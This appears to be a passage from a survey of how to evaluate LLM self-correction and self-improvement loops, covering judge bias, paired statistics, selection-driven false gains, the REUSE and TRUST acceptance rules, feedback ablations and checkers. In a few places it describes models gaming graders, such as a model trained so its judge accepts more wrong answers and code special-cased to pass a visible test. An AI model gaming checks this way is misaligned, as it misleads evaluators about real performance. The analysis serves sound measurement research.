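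Judges not used in training also accepted more wrong answers from Zhou's model after it was trained. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48% to 57%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55%, even though all of them had to agree. The wrong answers that were accepted were shorter on average after training, so controlling for length would not have caught them.

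### Why a held-out test can inherit the bias

An audit is an evaluation on tasks, and with a grader, that played no part in developing the system. New tasks alone are not enough. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, show this with a simple model. The judge used during development gives each system a score equal to its true quality, plus a systematic bias *b*, plus noise. The audit's grader shares a fraction λ of that bias. If its remaining errors average zero for every system that development might select, then:

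**expected audited gain = true gain + λ × change in *b***

Suppose revision improves a set of reports by 1 point out of 100 and makes them sound more authoritative, which adds 8 points to the development judge's bias. The development score rises by 9 points. On new reports, a related judge with λ = 0.5 shows a gain of 5 points, and an independent one with λ = 0 shows the true gain of 1. If revision had instead made the reports 2 points worse, the related judge would still show a gain of 2. Testing on more reports would narrow the error bars but would not remove the related judge's bias.

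The fraction λ depends on a judge's errors, not on who made it. In one of Zhou's runs, the published error rates imply that the pass rate rose by about 20 points with the model's own judge, 12 with Gemma and 5 with Llama, while accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. That gives a λ of roughly 0.6 for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama, and scoring with either one would still have shown an improvement. Calculating λ requires knowing the true gain, which can't be inferred from agreement between two model judges.

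The effect can determine whether a system appears to beat its rivals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-improving system whose tasks include writing proofs. A panel that included the system's own grader scored its prover above a human-designed baseline. Without that grader, the prover scored 4.03 and the baseline 4.08.

### Checking a grader in practice

1. Save the full text of every round, and report how many answers the program could not read in each, counting those cut off by the length limit separately.
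2. Report content change, format recovered and format lost alongside the total.
3. Re-grade the stored text of both answers by another method, such as forced re-reading.
4. Hide from judges which draft is the revision. Show each pair in both orders, and remove giveaways such as "here is the corrected version".
5. Compare the judge's verdicts with executable tests, known answers or blinded people, separately for first and revised answers.

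The new method of reading answers also needs to be checked on answers that the old program could already read. Chen and colleagues required their continuation test to reproduce at least 90% of a sample of 40 such answers. On two sets of science questions it reproduced only 28% and 43%, which revealed that the old program had often read the wrong letter.

The fifth step matters because revision can change the judge's error rates. If an experimenter knows how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers, the pass rate gives an estimate of accuracy:

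**accuracy = (pass rate − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)**

Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. With these rates and the judge's pass rate of 71.6%, the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 21%. After training, the pass rate in the same run was about 92%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 85% if the old error rates are used. But by then the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers, and with the new rates the estimate is again about 20%. Even with the right rates, such a judge is of little use, because it accepts right answers only 5.9 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A one-point error in the pass rate therefore shifts the estimate by 17 points.

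Changing a judge's instructions may be enough to improve it. Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute each one, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. In the programming test, it reduced the inflation for an 8B judge but increased it for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires an answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't work for essays.

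For essays and advice, a panel of model judges helps somewhat. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote across five model families reduced judges' preference for their own answers but did not remove it. Scoring each criterion separately also produced much less self-preference than choosing between two texts, though in medical conversations judges still favoured their own answers more on communication than on accuracy. People who don't know which draft is which can provide a reference, but they too can prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, so they need to check the claims in both drafts, not only say which they prefer.

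## Separating a real gain from noise and selection

Even with perfect grading, a measured gain can vanish on another set of questions. Suppose a model can answer 80% of all questions of some kind. Its score on different sets of 150 will vary around 80%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 150), or 3.3 percentage points, so anything from 74% to 86% would be unremarkable.

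### The same questions for both answers

If the first answers came from one set of 150 questions and the revised answers from another, both scores would contain this error. When both come from the same questions, most of it cancels, because a hard question counts against both answers. Only the questions that revision repairs or spoils affect the difference. If these make up shares *b* and *c* of all *n* questions, then:

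**standard error of the change = √[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) ÷ *n*]**

Suppose revision repairs 12 answers out of 150 and spoils 6, a gain of 4 points. The standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 4.4 if the original and revised answers came from separate sets of questions. Even so, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 9.5. A simple test ignores the unchanged questions and treats the other 18 as coin tosses. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 18 tosses 12% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that revision helps.

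The paired counts can also affect how strongly a drop in accuracy suggests real harm. GPT-4's fall from 191 to 183 right answers in Huang and colleagues' test could mean that it changed eight right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or that it changed 17 and corrected nine. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, less than 1% of the time in the first case and 17% of the time in the second.

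Mirzaei used a paired bootstrap, which also works when no simple formula applies. A program draws 150 questions at random from the original 150, allowing repeats and keeping both methods' results for each question together. It calculates the difference in accuracy between the methods, then repeats both steps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those differences forms the confidence interval.

### The smallest gain a test can detect

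Across 28 of Mirzaei's comparisons, each on 150 paired questions, the standard errors ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, with a median of 2.6. At the median, a measured difference must exceed 5.1 points for its confidence interval to exclude zero, so differences smaller than five or six points were usually indistinguishable from noise.

The test is less sensitive than that threshold suggests. If the true gain were exactly 5.1 points, the measured gain would fall below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.3 points. Detecting a true gain of two points as reliably would take roughly 2,000 questions, more than the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set. Yang and colleagues found that one model's right answers rose from 46 to 48 out of 60 after revision, but 60 problems are far too few to establish a gain that small. A non-significant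 result means only that the effect probably lies inside the interval, not that revision has no effect.

### New questions and new runs

A score can change because the questions change or because the model samples different answers to the same questions. A model that always gets the same 120 of 150 questions right will score the same on a repeat run, but its score could change on a new set of questions. If a model instead has an 80% chance of getting any question right, its score varies as much on a repeat run as on new questions. The standard error is 3.3 points for both models.

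Mirzaei ran each randomised method once and warns that resampling questions leaves out the variation between runs, so some intervals may be too narrow. This warning is overcautious when a model samples independently for each question, because the bootstrap already measures the variation due to luck on individual questions. But the bootstrap misses luck that affects a whole run. A loop may happen to find a good prompt early, or a training run may have a favourable random start, and either can raise accuracy across the whole test. Testing the result of that one run on more questions cannot reveal this luck, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure.

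### Many comparisons

At the usual 5% significance threshold, a comparison between two equally good methods gives a false alarm one time in 20. Seven independent comparisons give at least one false alarm 30% of the time, and 36 do so 84% of the time.

The Holm–Bonferroni procedure corrects for multiple comparisons using p-values. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good. The experimenter checks the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, and the divisor drops by one for each p-value after that. Only the results before the first failure count as significant.

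Before correction for multiple comparisons, 15 of Mirzaei's 36 intervals excluded zero. Only one of those favoured a method over voting. A single chain of thought from the 3B model scored 5.7 points higher than voting on MATH-500, with an interval from 0.4 to 11.1. Reported alone, this would have counted as a significant win. But its p-value, about 0.034, was the second smallest of seven for that model and benchmark, so it had to be below 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, to remain significant. Correcting within each model and benchmark removed this win and four of the 14 losses.

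How much to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A claim that at least one method differs from voting on at least one benchmark requires correcting for all 36 comparisons, while a claim about one method on one benchmark, chosen in advance, requires less correction. Readers cannot correct for comparisons that a paper leaves out, such as revision prompts that were tried and dropped.

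### A loop that accepts useless changes

Unreported attempts distort results most when the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how large a gain this selection can produce by itself. In their example, a loop scores a starting system and then 99 proposed changes, none of which affects true performance, on a fixed development set. It accepts any change that scores higher than the current system.

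Because the current system always holds the highest score so far, a proposal is accepted only if it sets a new record. The first proposal has a one in two chance of beating the starting system. The second has a one in three chance of being the highest of three scores, and the last has a one in 100 chance of being the highest of all. The average number of acceptances is therefore:

**1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2**

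The final score is the highest of 100. If the chance errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 standard errors above the true value. The starting score equals the true value on average, so the average reported gain is also 2.51 standard errors, or about 8 points for a model that is 80% accurate on 150 questions. The loop appears to raise accuracy from 80% to 88%, but the final system would score about 80% on new questions.

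| Useless proposals | Average number accepted | False gain in standard errors | False gain for the 80% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.54 | 5.0 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51 | 8.2 points |
| 999 | 6.5 | 3.24 | 10.6 points |

The false gain depends on the total number of candidates the loop scores, so 99 rounds with one proposal each produce the same average gain as 11 rounds with nine. A researcher who starts with one revision prompt, tries nine others and reports the best can expect the average false gain in the first row, even without an automated loop.

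This calculation assumes that the chance errors are independent, as they would be if each candidate answered its own set of questions. In practice, the candidates usually share one set, and a small change to a prompt leaves most answers the same. An easy set raises every score together, which does not help one candidate beat another. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For example, if exactly one of any two versions of the 80% model is right on 10% of the questions, the correlation is about 0.69 and the false gain from 99 proposals falls from 8.2 to 4.6 points. The number of acceptances hardly changes, although tied scores reduce it a little, and the loop would accept nothing if every version gave identical results.

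Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer their figure as a reference point, not an upper limit. A proposer that can see which questions the system failed may write changes that fit only those questions, which could make the false gain larger. Many real proposals are also harmful, and a lucky score can get one accepted.

Scoring the winners again can reveal the effect of selection, because their first scores tend to be higher than their later ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study that re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates from a system called Athanor. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without selection, chance would produce that result for about half.

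### Fresh tasks and null controls

The simplest remedy is to score the starting and final systems on held-out tasks. A loop that accepted only useless changes would then show an average gain of zero. This works only if the experimenter doesn't use those tasks to pick the best round or adjust the loop, because the reported score would then again be the best of several. There also have to be enough tasks, since a real gain of 4 points may well go undetected with 150 questions.

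A null control measures the false gain directly. The experimenter runs the same loop with the same number of candidates, but with shuffled feedback or changes that cannot help, and sees how far the score rises. This needs no assumption about independence because the control uses the same questions as the real loop. One control run is not enough because the false gain varies between runs. In the independent example with 99 proposals, it averages 8.2 points with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

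One suitable control for a single round of self-correction is a plain retry. Another is a retry with criticism written for a different question. If accuracy rises by 6 points with real criticism and by 4 with a plain retry, the second attempt itself accounts for 4 points and the criticism adds 2. Mismatched criticism also controls for the extra text, but it may confuse the model and make real criticism look better than it is. Running both controls guards against this.

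Chen, Zhu and Zheng found null controls in 17 of 90 studies (19%) whose authors described their systems as recursively self-improving. That may be an undercount, since the share was 28% in a smaller sample that people checked. Another 17 of the 90 used an acceptance rule that allowed for noise.

### REUSE

A noise-aware rule requires stronger evidence for each change, which stops false gains from building up during the search. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a loop can accept useless changes. It can pick the luckiest of several candidates in a round, test many times, or base later candidates on earlier results from the same questions. Counting the tests is enough to correct for the first two. The third is harder to correct for, because a proposer that sees scores can gradually adapt to the evaluation set.

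Their method, REUSE, limits what the proposer can learn:

1. Before the search starts, the experimenter draws a fixed evaluation set, separate from the data used for development.
2. The proposer suggests changes using the development data and the record of earlier acceptances and rejections. It never sees a score from the evaluation set.
3. A program runs the candidate and the current system on the whole evaluation set. It counts the tasks on which only the candidate succeeds and those on which only the current system succeeds.
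4. It applies the coin-toss test to those counts and accepts the candidate if the p-value is below a threshold. If several candidates pass, it takes the one with the largest measured gain.
5. The proposer learns only the decision.

Because the proposer learns so little, it is possible to list everything it could have learned. If it has made three submissions and had two accepted, there are only three possible histories, one for each submission that could have been the rejected one. Each history leads to a particular next candidate, so the threshold can be strict enough to cover all of them, including those that never arose. When the loop submits one candidate at a time, the threshold for test number *t* after *p* acceptances is:

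**threshold = ½ × 0.05 ÷ [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × number of possible histories]**

The factor of one half reserves part of the error allowance for estimating the size of each gain. With probability at least 95%, every change accepted during the run is a true improvement. This guarantee holds only if the evaluation tasks are drawn at random from the tasks that matter and the proposer receives only the accept-or-reject decisions.

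The threshold starts at one in 160 and falls to one in 28,800 by the fourth test, after two acceptances. If a candidate changes the result on 18 of 150 questions, it passes the first test with 15 improvements and 3 losses, a gain of 8 points. It passes the fourth test only if all 18 changes are improvements. More questions make smaller gains detectable. The smallest gain the method can reliably detect is roughly √(2*dL* ÷ *n*), where *d* is the share of questions with different results, *L* is the natural logarithm of one divided by the threshold, and *n* is the number of questions. With 2,000 questions and the same 12% share of changed results, this is about 2.5 points at the first test and 3.5 at the fourth.

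Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classification problem, predicting forest type from terrain data. Qwen2.5-7B proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's settings in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each rule 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000. They used 50,000 other examples to judge whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted (2,000) | False | Final gain | Accepted (10,000) | False | Final gain |
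|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 426 | 71 | 7.19 |
| 5% threshold for every candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 243 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 5% split equally over 1,600 possible tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 194 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 177 | 0 | 7.19 |

The accepted and false counts are totals over 30 runs, and the gains are average percentage points per run. With 2,000 examples, the rule of keeping the highest score made at least one false acceptance in every run, yet its final classifier was as good as the one from REUSE. Its mistakes were small, the worst being a loss of 0.89 points. In this experiment, REUSE therefore produced a more reliable record of improvements but not a better classifier.

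The comparison also reflects more than the acceptance rule, because REUSE first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and submitted only the promising ones. When it tested one candidate in every round, REUSE again made no false acceptances, but with 2,000 examples it accepted only one change per run on average. A separate experiment with weaker screening isolated the effect of the test. REUSE rejected all nine useless candidates that reached the test and accepted 47 real improvements, while a version that accepted every submission made six false acceptances in ten runs.

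REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain using only the evaluation set, but this minimum is much lower than the true gain. With 2,000 examples, the average certified gain was 0.92 points, while the measured gain was 7.02. The certificate subtracts a margin of error for each accepted change, and these margins add up. Comparing the final system directly with the first requires only one margin, which raised the certified gain to 3.10 points.

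### Limiting the share of harmful changes

Preventing every false acceptance may be stricter than a developer needs. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted changes that lower true performance by at least some tolerated amount. A run that accepts nothing counts as zero. Their rule, TRUST, works like a series of bets:

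1. At the start, the developer sets a maximum false evolution rate, which serves as an error budget for the whole run.
2. Before each test, a language model reads the proposed change and the history and decides how much of the remaining budget to spend. Multiplying that amount by one more than the number of changes accepted so far gives the error level for the test, up to a cap.
3. A program draws validation tasks one at a time and runs both systems on each.
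4. It keeps a running total of evidence, called an e-value, which starts at 1. The total rises when the candidate does better than the tolerated loss would predict and falls when it does worse.
5. It accepts the candidate as soon as the e-value reaches one divided by the error level. If the tasks run out first, the current system stays.

If the candidate is unacceptably worse, the bets are fair at best, so the e-value averages at most 1. It therefore reaches 100 in at most 1% of such cases, even though the program checks it after every task. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the language model judges the proposals, because the error level is fixed before the test begins.

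In the experiments, the budget was 0.30 and the tolerated loss was 10 points. Dividing the budget equally over 30 rounds gives a first error level of 0.01, so the e-value has to reach 100. If each bet risks 15% of the current evidence on a pass-or-fail task, the e-value is multiplied by 1.18 when only the candidate succeeds, 0.85 when only the current system succeeds, and 1.02 when they tie. With enough ties, the rule would therefore accept a change that does nothing, because it tests only whether the candidate is less than 10 points worse.

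An acceptance in the first round would lower the bar in the second from 100 to 50, whereas REUSE becomes stricter after each acceptance. A single false acceptance breaks the REUSE guarantee. The other method limits the share of accepted changes that are false, and one false acceptance makes up a smaller share of a longer list.

The TRUST guarantee is loose, since it permits an average of 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more. It also depends on an assumption about how much reusing validation tasks inflates scores. The proposer can see past results, so the rule includes an allowance for this inflation, but Gao and colleagues cannot estimate the right allowance from data. In one setting, 23% of accepted changes brought no improvement when the rule had no allowance. That share fell to 10% with the allowance they used and to zero with one three times as large.

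In the experiments, agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflow on three benchmarks with two models, over 30 rounds and five runs per setting. A rule that accepted any higher validation score accepted changes that brought no improvement 45.59% of the time on average, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The lower figure comes from only two of 30 runs, so it is imprecise. The researchers also judged improvement on only 300 test questions, too few to reliably classify changes of a point or two.

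TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the improving candidates, depending on the setting, compared with 38% to 60% for the simpler rule. Its average final gain was still slightly higher (24.8 points against 23.6), although the simpler rule did better in two of the six settings. Two much stricter rules limited the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run. One accepted no changes, and the other accepted three across all its runs. Rejecting most improvements did little to reduce TRUST's gain, because most of it came from a few large ones. A system that improves only through many small steps would lose much more.

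## Testing correction that relies on tests, tools or a proof checker

When a program can check an answer, the model no longer has to find its own mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works well on tasks with reliable outside feedback of this kind. In a correction loop, the checker's result determines when to stop, which protects right answers, and the checker may also describe what is wrong. A model that tries again from scratch benefits just as much from knowing when to stop, so an experiment has to test whether the description adds anything.

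### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators labelled the first wrong step in solutions to four of the puzzles, and a program labelled most of the solutions to the fifth. The annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, matched these labels on only 52.9% of solutions on average.

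To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, the researchers told it where the mistake was. The model kept the steps before it, wrote a different version of the wrong step and continued from there. In a control, a program picked the location at random.

| Puzzle | Repair rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Damage rate, true location | Damage rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
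| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Random locations produced 29% to 59% as many repairs as true ones, so much of the benefit came from a second try. Using the true location still added 7 to 24 points. The damage rates are imprecise because each puzzle had only 45 to 88 right answers, but they matter when a model is already accurate. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on shuffled objects, the method would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

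These models date from 2023, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that later models still had trouble locating mistakes in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution.

### Planning and graph colouring

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. In graph colouring, the task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. A short program that checks every link is a sound checker for this task. As in oracle stopping, the correction loop stops when the checker accepts an answer, but this checker needs only the problem and the proposed colouring, so users could run it too.

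*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on colouring 100 small graphs. GPT-4 coloured 16 correctly at the first attempt. When it criticised its own answers for up to 15 rounds, it ended with one graph coloured correctly. It had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs, but never identified one as correct. When a sound checker judged the answers instead, GPT-4 solved about 40 graphs, whether the checker listed every conflict, named the first or only reported failure. It also solved 40 when it gave 15 independent answers per graph and the checker picked out any correct one.

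GPT-4 acted on the feedback, recolouring 94% of the links that the checker named as the first conflict. But it also recoloured 94% of the correctly coloured links that the experimenters falsely told it were wrong. Fixing one link evidently did little to solve the whole graph.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the comparison to Game of 24 and Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to restack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem disguised with unfamiliar names. Each figure is the percentage of 100 problems solved. With each of the three kinds of checker feedback, the model had up to 15 rounds.

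| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, pass or fail | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound checker, 15 fresh answers | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound checker, 25 fresh answers | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

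The researchers conclude that the content of criticism matters much less than earlier papers claimed. The results on three of the tasks fit this conclusion, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error solved 19 more problems than sampling 15 fresh answers and 15 more than sampling 25 fresh answers. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. One possible reason is that identifying the first invalid move in a plan also shows which earlier moves the model can keep. Fresh answers take less compute, because their prompts do not grow with each round.

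Blocksworld is also the only task where GPT-4 improved by checking its own answers, although it still did worse than with any sound checker. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) had already reported that self-checking did worse than a sound checker in planning, and attributed the gap to the model's poor verification.

### Code repair against independent samples

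Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repair with sampling the same number of programs independently. In their repair loop, a model writes several programs, a computer runs the tests, and the model explains each failure and rewrites the failed program.

The result depended on the balance between initial programs and repairs. On the APPS programming problems, GPT-4 did 5% better than independent sampling, in relative terms, when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 3% worse when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that one of them is close to a solution. GPT-3.5 improved only slightly on APPS, and only with many initial programs. These comparisons favour repair because they count programs but not the tokens used for explanations. However, Olausson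 and colleagues found the same overall trends when they counted tokens.

Better explanations helped much more. When 16 programmers explained failures in 40 of GPT-4's programs, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when it used its own explanations. The researchers quickly read the explanations and judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be wrong, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The test output was available in both cases, so GPT-4's interpretation of it limited its repairs.

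Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven newer models and found that up to four rounds of repair raised HumanEval scores by 4.9 to 17.1 points. Arimbur also compared repair with five independent samples for four of the models, and the results were closer. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with sampling, a difference of four problems. Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair, Qwen3 32B tied, and Llama 3.1 8B did better with sampling.

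Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens than sampling (112,000 against 231,000 for the 70B model). But repair stopped at the first success, while sampling drew five programs for every problem. With the same stopping rule, sampling would have used roughly 60,000 to 80,000 tokens if its first samples were about as accurate as the first answers in the repair run. The two methods also used different sampling temperatures, so the experiment can't show how much the error messages contributed.

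### The feedback ablation

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to see what each part contributes. For correction with a checker, it needs three versions that start from the same failed answers and have the same checker, temperature and budget:

1. **Full feedback:** the prompt shows the failed answer and the checker's message.
2. **Pass or fail only:** the prompt shows the failed answer and says that it is wrong.
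3. **Fresh attempts:** the prompt repeats the original task and mentions no failure.

The difference between the first two conditions gives the value of the message, and the difference between the last two gives the effect of showing the model its failed answer. The temperature must be above zero, or every fresh attempt will be the same.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) ran this ablation with Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 short Python problems, allowing up to eight retries. The table splits the gain from full feedback into its parts, in percentage points. In one row, the parts differ from the total by 0.1 points because of rounding.

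| Model | One attempt | Effect of fresh attempts | Effect of showing the failed program | Effect of adding test output | Score with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | +18.3 | −6.1 | 0.0 | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | +18.0 | −6.9 | +2.6 | 73.5% |
| 7B | 70.9% | +11.1 | −1.9 | +0.8 | 81.0% |

Full feedback raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but fresh attempts alone would have raised it by 18.3. The test output had no statistically significant effect at any model size. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Asking the model to write a diagnosis first reduced this copying. With the 7B model, this method scored 0.8 points higher than fresh attempts, a difference that could be due to chance, and used 2.5 times as many output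 tokens.

Showing a failed program did less harm to models with better first attempts, across six configurations from two model families. Six configurations are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that large models are harmed as much.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the message mattered more. The experiment covered 290 combinations of model and task in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. Each version of the experiment allowed four more attempts. Starting fresh solved 26 combinations, while showing the model its failed code solved 8. Adding generic bullet points alongside the code raised this to 11, and replacing those points with facts from the test run raised it to 26. The facts therefore made up for the harm of showing the failed code, but did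 no better than leaving the code out. In a small separate sample, the facts had no advantage over the generic points.

A badly chosen control can fail to separate the effect of a checker's feedback from the effect of knowing when to stop. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o-mini built graphs to a specification over three rounds. Quality was 0.749 when it retried without a checker and 0.795 when a checker reported only pass or fail. More detailed messages added about 0.015. The paper identifies the richness of the error signal as the main factor, but 75% of the gain came from adding the pass/fail result. Because the control had no checker, that 75% may include the benefit of knowing when to stop.

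### More detailed messages

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, use information theory to explain why a bare verdict offers so little guidance. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits would fix a program. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, but testing one edit yields only 0.011 bits on average. For a given program and test, let *L* be the location of the fault, and let *I* measure how much a message could reveal about it. Then:

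***I*(*L*; verdict) ≤ *I*(*L*; output) ≤ *I*(*L*; trace)**

A trace records the values of variables as the program runs. The inequality limits what a message could reveal, but a model may fail to use the information the message contains.

Adnan and Kuhn compared traces with fresh attempts on tasks that four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, had failed to solve in one attempt and five repairs. Each method got six more calls. On BigCodeBench, the models solved 299 of 1,014 tasks with traces and 227 with fresh attempts. (The abstract reports 26.7% for traces, but the counts for the four models add up to 29.5%.) The advantage of traces grew from 9 tasks with the smallest model to 24 with the largest. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems are harder and more algorithmic, the models solved 22 of 449 tasks with traces and 29 with fresh attempts, a difference that chance could explain.

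The experiment did not give the ordinary error messages a second run of six calls, so the gain on BigCodeBench may not be specific to traces. A second run alone could have solved more tasks because some of the original failures were bad luck. A single fresh call solved 9.4% of those tasks. More detail was not always better, as tracing every failing test solved 261 tasks, fewer than tracing only the first.

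Pointing to the probable fault may be more useful than describing the whole run. *FLARE* (2026) adds a diagnostic model that predicts which line is faulty. Adding its prediction to the test output raised the BigCodeBench score from 53.8% to 58.5% with the smaller of two search budgets, and from 59.5% to 69.7% with the larger.

Models also differ greatly in how well they use exact feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules such as an exact word count, and a program reported every violation for up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3 32B did so in only 56.0%. In one comparison that started from identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM-4 9B in 8.3%. The best current models can follow exact feedback on such tasks, but these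 scores don't measure how many of the cases fresh attempts would also have solved.

### Visible and hidden tests

A developer's existing tests are legitimate feedback, but an experiment should not reuse them for the final score. Suppose a leap-year function wrongly accepts 1900, and the model sees the failed test. The model could pass that test by adding a line that rejects 1900, but the function would still wrongly accept 2100. Only a test the model has not seen would catch this error.

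Olausson and colleagues, Arimbur and Verma all scored programs with the same tests that supplied the feedback, as did Adnan and Kuhn on BigCodeBench. This favours repair over fresh attempts, because only repair uses feedback from those tests. The bias can't explain Verma's negative result, but it makes the small advantages for repair in Arimbur's experiment and for traces on BigCodeBench less certain.

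LiveCodeBench has both visible and hidden tests, but Adnan and Kuhn's loop received a message when a hidden test failed. The message contained no details, but it still made the loop continue when a real user's loop would have stopped. On the visible tests alone, 28.5% of the previously failed problems passed with traces, against 27.8% under the original repair loop, so hidden tests do not fully explain why traces failed there. If a program uses the wrong algorithm, its trace may only show that the program did what the model wrote.

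A clean design uses visible tests to give feedback and decide when to stop, then runs the hidden tests once, on the program the loop submits. İşcan kept the hidden tests out of the prompts but counted a task as solved if any of an arm's programs passed both sets. The comparison between arms is still fair, but the scores may overstate how often a user would get a correct program, since a user can't choose among programs with tests they don't have.

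### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Even without feedback, a program can pass an incomplete set of tests by luck. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a model's attempts at a task are right with probability *p*, and wrong but accepted with probability *f*. If the checker accepts every right answer and the model keeps trying until one passes, then:

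**chance that the accepted answer is right = *p* ÷ (*p* + *f*)**

With *p* = 20% and *f* = 5%, the limit is 80%, however many attempts the model makes. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt would still be better.

Extra attempts can do harm when a wrong answer is worse than none. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with *p* = 60% and *f* = 2%, and half are hard, with *p* = 1% and *f* = 4%. Each accepted answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and no answer scores zero. The average score rises from 0.28 with one attempt to 0.40 with four, then falls to 0.17 with a hundred. By the fourth attempt, the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks it will ever solve, and most answers accepted later are wrong answers to hard tasks. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

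Their results suggest that this problem affects weak models most. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Both could be true if stronger models make fewer but subtler mistakes. The same paper found that adding model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted when the judges share blind spots. Tests written by the model itself can also share the faults of the code they are supposed to check, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026).

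An experimenter can estimate *f* by running the accepted programs on a larger hidden test set. Each version in the ablation needs its own estimate, because a model that sees the tests may learn to pass them without solving the task.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, which makes the check sound. It is also available in real use, because a mathematician can apply it to an open problem without knowing the answer. When an AI system produces a proof that Lean accepts, as several did in 2026, the proof is correct whether or not the model can recognise its own errors, even if it made thousands of failed attempts first.

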